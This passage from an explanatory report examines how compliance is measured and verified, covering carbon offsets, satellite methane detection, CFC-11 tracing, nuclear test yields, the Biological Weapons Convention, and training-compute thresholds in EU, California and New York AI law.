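| Baseline 10 percent too high, no improvement | 110,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

In the second case, a 10 percent error in the baseline triples the number of credits, because that number is a small difference between two large ones. In the third case, the factory has changed nothing and still has 10,000 credits to sell. If a European power station buys them to emit 10,000 tonnes more than its permits allow, the world's emissions rise by 10,000 tonnes. An inspector who visited both sites could still find that each had reported its emissions accurately.

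A baseline rule that is right on average can still award too many credits, because owners know their own plans better than the regulator does, and those who were going to cut emissions anyway have the most to gain from applying.

Checking offsets also costs more. Sigman cites a study of 28 projects that spent an average of $0.30 per tonne on monitoring and verification, about five times the Irish figure for capped plants. The reductions may come from thousands of farms or a large forest, where there is no chimney or fuel bill to check, and they are often in countries with more corruption.

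From August 2008 to February 2010, offset credits sold for an average of €1.64 less than ordinary permits, a discount of roughly a tenth. Sigman considers whether this gap reflects the risk that a government would reject a credit, and finds little sign that buyers were worried. Rejection is the only risk a buyer needs to care about, because a plant can use a credit that represents no real reduction in place of a permit if the regulator accepts it. In most markets, buyers complain when they get less than they paid for, but here the buyer and the seller both gain from a generous baseline.

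Sigman argues that allowing offsets increases the supply of credits and lowers the permit price, which reduces the temptation to cheat. This is a good argument about plants that hold too few permits, but it does not help with credits that fail to represent real reductions, because a plant that surrenders an approved credit has broken no rule.

### How many credits were real

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst et al., 2024) gives the broadest estimate. It combined 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects with 51 studies of similar measures that had earned no credits. The projects had received credits for almost a billion tonnes, about a fifth of all credits ever issued. The paper estimated that less than 16 percent of these credits represented real reductions.

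The share was 11 percent for efficient cookstoves, 25 percent for preventing deforestation and 68 percent for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a refrigerant. For wind power in China and forest management in the United States, the studies found no statistically significant reduction. The Chinese result matters for Europe because Chinese wind and hydroelectric projects supplied many of the Clean Development Mechanism's credits.

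HFC-23 probably did best because its conditions are closest to those of a capped plant. The gas leaves through a pipe where a meter can measure it, and a factory has little reason to pay for its destruction without credits or a legal requirement. Owners could still manipulate the baseline, even if the meters correctly recorded how much gas was destroyed. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, found that plants produced unprecedented amounts of waste gas once they could earn more credits by destroying more of it.

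Researchers cannot observe the true baseline, so they have to infer it from comparisons. For forests, they can compare a protected area with similar land that has no project. For wind power in India, Calel and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, used data on 1,350 wind farms, some of them built without credits. If a farm with credits looked at least as profitable as one built without them, its owner would very likely have built it without credits too. On this test, at least 52 percent of the approved credits went to farms that would probably have been built anyway. The true share could be higher, because the test catches only the obvious cases.

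The 16 percent figure should not be applied to every offset on sale today. It covers only the kinds of project that researchers had studied, perhaps because some already looked suspicious, and many of the credits were issued under older rules. But the studies consistently find large errors that usually favour the seller. They also show that researchers can estimate additionality for a large group of projects some years later. Such estimates are useful for judging a programme, but they come too late and are too coarse to certify each tonne at the time of sale.

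The EU stopped accepting international credits in the ETS after 2020. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed letting companies use them again from 2036, according to CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026). That leaves time to write stricter baseline rules, but even under strict rules a baseline is an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project, which nobody can observe.

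### Methane becomes visible

Methane leaks from oil and gas fields are real events, whereas an offset's baseline is hypothetical, but for a long time governments could not detect most leaks. Fuel accounting does not work for leaks because a loss of 1 percent of a well's gas may be smaller than the error in its flow meters. Companies usually estimated leaks by multiplying the number of valves, tanks and compressors by a standard leak rate for each. This gave a plausible total for a typical field, but the total stayed the same if a valve was broken.

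Satellites changed this by measuring sunlight reflected from the ground. Methane absorbs particular infrared wavelengths, so a plume shows up as a patch where those wavelengths are weaker. Analysts convert the patch into a mass of excess methane and then estimate the leak rate from the wind:

*leak rate = excess methane × wind speed ÷ length of the plume*

If a plume 2,000 metres long contains 1,000 kilograms of excess methane and the wind blows at 4 metres per second, the site is leaking 2 kilograms per second, or 7.2 tonnes an hour. A 25 percent error in the wind speed produces a 25 percent error in the result. That would be far too imprecise for trading permits, but it is good enough to alert an operator to a serious leak. Sharper images also let analysts trace large leaks to a particular site. Small leaks remain hard to see, as do any that stop before the satellite passes or occur under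 cloud.

Finding a methane leak does not guarantee that anyone repairs it. The UN Environment Programme sends governments and companies alerts about large plumes, but the alerts carry no penalty. Its *An Eye on Methane* (2025) reported that recipients had responded to only 12 percent of the alerts, up from 1 percent a year earlier.

The EU's methane regulation, in force since August 2024, will require importers of oil, gas and coal to show that the producer monitors, reports and verifies its methane emissions to a standard equivalent to the EU's own. Satellite images can reveal a large undeclared leak, but they cannot establish that a whole year's production was clean, so the rules also need instruments on the ground and independent verifiers.

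These import rules have not yet taken effect. They were due to start on 1 January 2027, but negotiators for the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament agreed on 19 November 2026 to postpone them to 1 January 2029. Pollution Online's *Methane Regulation* (2026), a reprint of the Council's statement, adds that importers and EU producers will have until 5 August 2030, instead of 2028, to start reporting methane intensity, the amount of methane emitted per unit of fuel. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026), Parliament approved the deal a week later by 341 votes to 224, but the Council still had to formally endorse it.

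Importers had warned that they might not find enough fuel that met the rules while conflict in the Middle East was straining supplies. Euronews' *EU delays methane rules in latest retreat from Green Deal* (2026) also pointed to pressure from the fossil fuel industry. Nobody needed to dispute the satellite readings to win the delay. Satellites had made it possible to govern leaks abroad, but enforcing the rules still meant turning away fuel during a shortage. The EU may also have too few independent verifiers, a question the Commission must examine by January 2028.

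## Treaty checks on ozone gases, nuclear tests and biological weapons

The EU can turn fuel away at its border, but a government that suspects another state of breaking a treaty usually has to rely on what it can measure without that state's help. It can measure a great deal about ozone-depleting gases this way, but almost nothing about biological weapons.

### A banned gas in the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each member reports every year how much of each chemical it produced, imported and exported. No international inspectors visit the factories, so a government can file a false report, or an honest one that omits factories it does not know about. The treaty required all members to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2010. Reported production of CFC-11, a CFC used mainly in insulating foam, had been close to zero since 2006.

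The air provides an independent check. CFC-11 lasts for about 50 years and mixes through the whole atmosphere, so stations in remote places can measure how much there is in total. Scientists then calculate the world's emissions:

*emissions = amount destroyed naturally − fall in the total*

In round numbers, if sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys 110,000 tonnes in a year and the total falls by only 50,000, emissions were 60,000 tonnes. Some emissions are lawful leaks from old foam and refrigerators. But after 2012 the total fell only about half as fast as before. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that global emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year. The margin is one standard deviation, which should contain the true figure about two times in three. The team warned that changes in the upper atmosphere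 could mean the real increase was as little as half that size.

Remote stations could not show where the gas came from. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) looked for the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, using frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The concentration at these stations jumps when the wind has recently crossed a polluted area, and a computer model of the weather can trace the air's path backwards. A single jump could have come from anywhere along that path, but only certain maps of emissions fit thousands of readings from different wind directions.

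The maps showed that eastern China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Rigby and colleagues could not attribute the rest because plumes thin out as they travel, so a station has to be fairly close to the source and take readings often. The two stations gave good coverage only of the part of China where about 35 percent of its people live. No other region with suitable data showed a significant increase, but many possible sources had no such station nearby. The rest of the rise could have come from western China or another country, and it may have been smaller than estimated, given the error in the global figure.

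Rigby and colleagues concluded that the extra gas came from new production, not from faster leaks in old foam. Emissions of two related chemicals support this conclusion. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and often produce CFC-12 alongside it, and eastern China emitted more carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 than expected after 2013. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11.

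Eastern China's CFC-11 emissions fell by 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year between 2014–2017 and 2019, when they were 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes a year, compared with 7,200 ± 1,500 in 2008–2012. The Chinese government had inspected factories and closed illegal plants after the reports, which probably helped. But emissions of the two related chemicals fell a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that production declined during 2017 and 2018. Some of that decline may have come before the first report. Foam made in the meantime will go on leaking CFC-11, and eastern China's stock of the gas may be up to 112,000 tonnes larger than it was before 2013.

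Scientists took about five years to establish that emissions had risen and another year to trace much of the rise. They succeeded because the breach was large. A secret factory that added 3,000 tonnes a year would have been well within the error of the global estimate.

### Measuring Soviet nuclear tests from abroad

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to a yield, or explosive energy, of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) is the main account of the treaty. The head of Nixon's arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these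 limits. The final limit reflected the aims of the American weapons programme, and AI thresholds set in FLOP could be bargained over in the same way.

Stations around the world could easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion, but measuring it was harder. Seismologists used P waves, the first waves to arrive from an explosion, to calculate its magnitude, and converted the magnitude into a yield:

*magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias*

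The United States derived the constants *A* and *B* from explosions of known yield, using its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The bias term allows for the rock under a particular test site. Rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy. The cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits that energy well, so an explosion of the same yield produced a larger signal there.

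If analysts ignore the bias, they overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(bias/*B*). The American values were secret, but suppose *B* is 0.75 and the bias is 0.3 magnitude units. The factor is then 10^0.4, or about 2.5, and a legal 150-kiloton test appears to be 377 kilotons. American scientists had seen this happen in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

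In 1977 the scientific panel that advised the US Air Force's monitoring centre agreed that Soviet readings needed a correction. To avoid underestimating Soviet tests, it chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. With half the correction, the legal test in the example would still appear to be 238 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) attributed what they called "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating" to the failure to allow properly for geology.

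### What an error of a factor of two allowed

Even with the right correction, readings still varied at random. In the 1970s American officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning 95 percent of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. More than half would fall between 118 and 190 kilotons.

Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. This wrongly suggested that the Soviet Union could safely test at twice the limit. A 300-kiloton test had less than 1 chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and the Soviet Union could not control which way the error went. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test would have about 1 chance in 5 of being measured at 150 or below, and three such tests would have less than 1 chance in 100 of all doing so.

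A single reading above the 150-kiloton limit was weak evidence of a violation, since half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would read above it. Analysts had to look at the whole set of tests, as the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment did in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and about as many American tests did when measured the same way. Both results were what analysts would expect if each country was obeying the limit.

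Seismologists could reduce the random error by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If *Z* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is

*F = K^(1/√Z)*

Combining three independent methods of estimating yield, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 2^0.58, or about 1.5. Combining methods does not remove bias in them, so the United States also needed to calibrate them by recording the signals from Soviet explosions whose yields it knew. The Office of Technology Assessment expected calibration and better methods to reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 1.3.

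The treaty required the two countries to exchange test-site data, including the yields of two calibration explosions for each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The Senate would not approve ratification, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. The exchanged data would not have fully resolved their doubts, because the treaty gave the United States no independent way to check the yields the Soviet Union declared.

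### The joint tests of 1988

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data, and each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX, a method that uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it does so indicates the yield. Officials claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable could shift the result by about 50 kilotons.

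According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140 kilotons. American officials said the test had been legal.

The governments completed new verification rules, and on 25 September 1990 the Senate unanimously consented to ratification. The joint tests had made this easier by supplying known yields and getting each side used to foreign instruments on its territory. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the long delay had more to do with politics than with measurement. The Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits on testing. CORRTEX suited them because it needs advance access to the test site, so it cannot detect secret tests and therefore cannot verify a complete ban. In 1979 the United States had also proposed an American seismic station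 inside the Soviet Union, then backed out after the Soviet government accepted.

Neither writer was neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up a seismic monitoring project with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. But Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had also concluded by 1987 that Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. The critics were right about the geology. It is harder to know how senators would have voted in 1980 with better yield estimates.

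Both countries seem to have kept to the limit for 14 years without agreeing on how to measure compliance. Complying was fairly easy because, after signing the treaty, each had almost two years to test larger warheads before the limit took effect.

### A suspected test too small to identify

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size, so monitors need to distinguish very small nuclear explosions from earthquakes and mining blasts. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network that can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The treaty is not yet in force because nine required states, including the United States, China and Russia, are not parties to it.

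In February 2026 the US State Department accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) described this as the first direct American charge that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. The evidence officials released was a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded at a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site. China called the accusation groundless.

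At first, CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on that date. Eleven days later, it added that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data were not sufficient to establish their cause.

American officials said that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Decoupling can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock and up to 70 in salt, according to a 2012 US National Academies report that Liang cites. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, starts from an American estimate of 10 tons and arrives at a true yield of 200 to 400 tons. It treats the higher figure as a strong sign that the explosion was nuclear, because permitted experiments use smaller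 blasts. This reasoning is circular, since the higher figure depends on assuming that China hid an explosion in a cavity.

SWP also suggests that the second event was the cavity collapsing. But the coordinates CTBTO gave for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, and *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, notes that both are well over 100 kilometres from the test site. These distances don't rule out a test, because such weak signals are hard to locate.

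In *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026), Ben Dando, head of seismology at the Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR, said the mixture of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. He thought a natural event was still possible, because the signal was weak and came from a single station. Satellite images were also inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

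More sensitive detection methods also pick up more events that are not nuclear tests. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of data for signals that resembled those of known past events, a technique that can lower the detection threshold tenfold. The search found 30 events in the wider region, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred at hours that suggested mining or other industry, and no analyst had yet reviewed them. If monitors treated every such signal as a possible nuclear test, they would accuse China every week, probably wrongly in most cases.

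China could probably resolve the question itself. Paul Richards, a geophysicist quoted in *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, believes that China's earthquake network has the data. The test ban treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of muffled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the Trump administration was seeking reciprocal visits to US and Chinese nuclear sites. If the visits included a calibration explosion at Lop Nur, seismologists could interpret the 2020 signal with more confidence, as they did with Soviet tests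 after 1988.

### A ban on biological weapons without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspections or monitoring body. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

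One reason is that the treaty has no measure, like the kiloton for nuclear tests, that separates legal activity from illegal. It allows members to keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that they can justify for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. An inspector could measure how much anthrax a laboratory held and still not know whether it was legal, because that depends on what the laboratory meant to do with it. Quantities are also a poor guide because a state can destroy its stockpile and regrow it within weeks from a few vials of bacteria. The compute limits in draft AI treaties are meant to avoid the need to judge intent.

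Politics also worked against verification. The Soviet Union refused to allow foreign inspectors on its territory. A British draft of 1969 would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the superpowers left this out of the final text. The United States did not press hard for inspections. Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought these weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons, and they expected the United States to lose little if the Soviet Union cheated.

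The Soviet Union violated the biological weapons treaty on a huge scale. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people at its height and worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States demanded an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on biological weapons, found this plausible.

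Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had been responsible. Meselson then took a team to the city to find out where the victims had been at the time of the leak. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The team calculated that the leak might have been as small as a few milligrams and was probably under a gram, far too little for any instrument abroad to detect.

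Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people such as Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute and defected to Britain in 1989. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four of the programme's sites and saw equipment that looked designed for weapons, including chambers for testing clouds of germs. Their hosts said the work was defensive, and the experts could not prove otherwise from the equipment alone.

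Inspectors with much greater powers can do better, as they did in Iraq. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, UN inspectors could search sites and examine import records, which few states would accept unless they had lost a war. The inspectors found that Iraq had bought tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons, and it disclosed much more after a senior official defected the following month.

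States agreed to ban biological weapons without being able to measure compliance, so a treaty can exist without measurement. Almost every country has now joined, and none openly claims to have biological weapons. The convention may have contributed to this, although many members probably never wanted such weapons. It did not stop the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, whose programme grew for more than a decade and shrank only after defections and the collapse of the state. The lack of verification also hurts members that comply, because they cannot prove that they do.

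Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began asking each other for annual declarations in the late 1980s, but nobody verifies them and many states do not file. In the 1990s members negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would probably miss cheating while exposing the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

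## Training compute as a legal threshold

Inspectors looking for biological weapons had no quantity that separated legal work from illegal. Lawmakers who wanted special rules for the most capable AI models had a similar problem, because nobody could list in advance what such a model would be able to do. They chose to use training compute, which developers already estimate for their own planning. The EU, California and New York have each written a training compute threshold into law, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

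### Why lawmakers chose compute

Developers train models with data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to count, but compute comes from physical chips. The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and as much power as a small town. A government can also block a particular buyer from getting chips, but it cannot block access to a published algorithm in the same way. Compute also has a unit, the FLOP, that is the same in every country.

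*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, adds the advantage that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas a capability evaluation needs a model to test.

A legal threshold based on training compute is useful only if compute is related to what models can do. According to the article, a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, but its practical abilities can improve suddenly. When OpenAI was developing GPT-3, the smaller versions could barely do arithmetic, and performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. These jumps make compute a poor guide to any particular ability, but they are also a reason to look closely at the largest models, which are the most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before.

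### The thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first threshold, a reporting requirement at 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's governor had vetoed a bill with the same threshold in 2024, but signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. New York followed with the RAISE Act. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
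|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | Duties apply since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
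| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP, for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. Models with high-impact capabilities face the Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer can contest the presumption by showing, for example with test results, that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The developer cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, and its duties continue while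 the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model equally capable or influential.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies allocate chips months ahead, the notice will often be due before training begins. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

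### Two ways to count FLOP

The Commission accepts any reasonable method of estimating compute and describes two. One starts from the model. For a standard language model,

*compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

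6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about this size, and the research group Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25.

The other method starts from the hardware:

*compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation*

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so 40 percent is realistic. If 16,000 chips each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, together they perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second at 40 percent utilisation. They need about 5.6 million seconds, or 65 days, to reach 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

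The two methods draw on different records, so their results can be checked against each other. The 16,000 chips could have performed 9 × 10^25 operations in 65 days at full speed. A developer that declared only 8 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, would have to explain why it left 91 percent of that expensive capacity unused.

Both methods can give inaccurate estimates. The same chips and days give 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP if utilisation was 30 percent and 4.5 × 10^25 if it was 50 percent. Many chips also run about twice as fast with less precise numbers, so an inspector needs to know which precision the developer used. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The formula based on parameters overestimates compute for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion at a time, its training would take about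 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, also lists complex designs among the obstacles to a standard method, and discusses the harder problem of undeclared training runs.

### What counts towards the total

Estimates may be off by up to 30 percent, and developers judge for themselves whether they have met that standard. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the allowed error. This is far looser than the 10 percent allowed for an American sulphur monitor, but the sulphur market had to charge for every ton, while the AI Act only requires knowing whether a model is above or below a threshold. Few models will be close enough to the threshold for the error to matter.

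The choice of what to count can matter more. The AI Act refers to *cumulative* compute, which the Commission interprets as everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, counts along with the main training run. So does work the developer does after release, which means a model can cross the threshold after it goes on sale.

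The compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training data produced by AI models, counts toward the threshold unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes compute for samples the developer discards, so a developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The guidelines have no separate rule for this. Compute used to adjust the model's parameters clearly counts, and compute used to generate the attempts presumably does too, since the attempts are a kind of private synthetic data. But a developer may leave out the compute used to train a reward model, a second model that scores the attempts. It may also leave out safety tests, failed experiments and research that only informed its staff. California's law likewise counts the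 compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, but does not mention synthetic data.

A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the main run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so hardly anyone will reach a third. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently do. The rule spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, but it is based on the assumption that a modification that uses little compute cannot change the risk much. Removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning may take very little compute.

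### Better algorithms

A FLOP of training yields more capability every year because researchers find better algorithms and prepare better data, whereas a ton of sulphur dioxide from a given chimney does about as much damage one year as the next.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

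*C = k × log(F) + b*

Here *k* is the gain from extra compute when the algorithms and data stay the same, and *b* is the quality of those algorithms and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama family, which share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

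*e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6*

The estimate depends heavily on *k*. One Llama generation alone gives a factor of 4, another gives 20, and the full range is from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year. Epoch AI's review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, puts the factor at several times a year and possibly ten or more. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI. MIRI's estimate is based only on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Some of those may have learned from the outputs of stronger models, whereas Ho and colleagues excluded models known to have been trained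 that way.

The table applies three of these rates to a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023, when EU lawmakers negotiated the threshold:

| Yearly improvement | Needed after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

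The last figure, 4.6 × 10^19 operations, is hard to believe. A single chip could perform that many in about a day and a half, and nobody trains a model as good as the best of 2023 that way. A rate of 60 may describe some capabilities for a while, but it cannot have held generally for three years. Even at the middle row's rate, a model as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind would now take less than 10^23 FLOP to train, which is the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

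Small developers may not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to a new model design, the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help large training runs more than small ones. If that is right, part of the measured improvement came from growing compute budgets, and a developer with a small budget cannot count on a sixfold gain. However, the finding rests partly on extrapolation from smaller experiments, and a run of 10^24 FLOP is fairly large, so this concern may apply less to it.

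The 30 percent error margin seems minor compared with all these rates. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they improve by 30 percent in less than two months. Regulators could require perfect FLOP counts and still know little more about what a model can do.

### Distillation and thinking for longer

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose one company distils another's 400-billion-parameter model into a 70-billion-parameter student, using 5 trillion tokens generated by the teacher. Training the student takes six operations per student parameter per token, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the tokens takes two operations per teacher parameter per token, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's rules count both, for a total of 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP, but exclude the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher. The student therefore stays below the threshold,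 even though all its training data came from a model well above it.

The Commission made this exclusion because the student's developer may not know how much compute went into the teacher. The guidelines are stricter about reused parameters. A developer that merges existing models, or starts training from one, must add those models' training compute to its own total. This rule blocks some of the ways to stay below a threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos identified in work cited in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026).

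It does nothing about the compute that a model uses after training, when it answers questions. A model can often do better by reasoning at length or by making many attempts. If it has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then 50 attempts give it a chance of

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 percent

This works only if someone can recognise the right answer, which is easy for a program that must run and harder for an essay. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, our 400-billion-parameter model would need 4 × 10^17 FLOP for all 50 attempts, about a hundred-millionth of its training compute. The user can decide to use this extra compute long after the developer has filed its estimate.

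Ansari suggests that if a model that answers immediately needs 10^26 FLOP of training to reach some capability, a model that spends more compute on each answer might need only 10^24. These figures are illustrative, not measured. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites evidence that many improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and fine-tuning, help as much as multiplying training compute by five, and that some help as much as multiplying it by more than twenty. None of the thresholds Ansari surveyed accounts for compute used after training.

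### How many models are above the line

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that were probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that level but could not rule out. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, because many developers keep the size of their models and training data secret.

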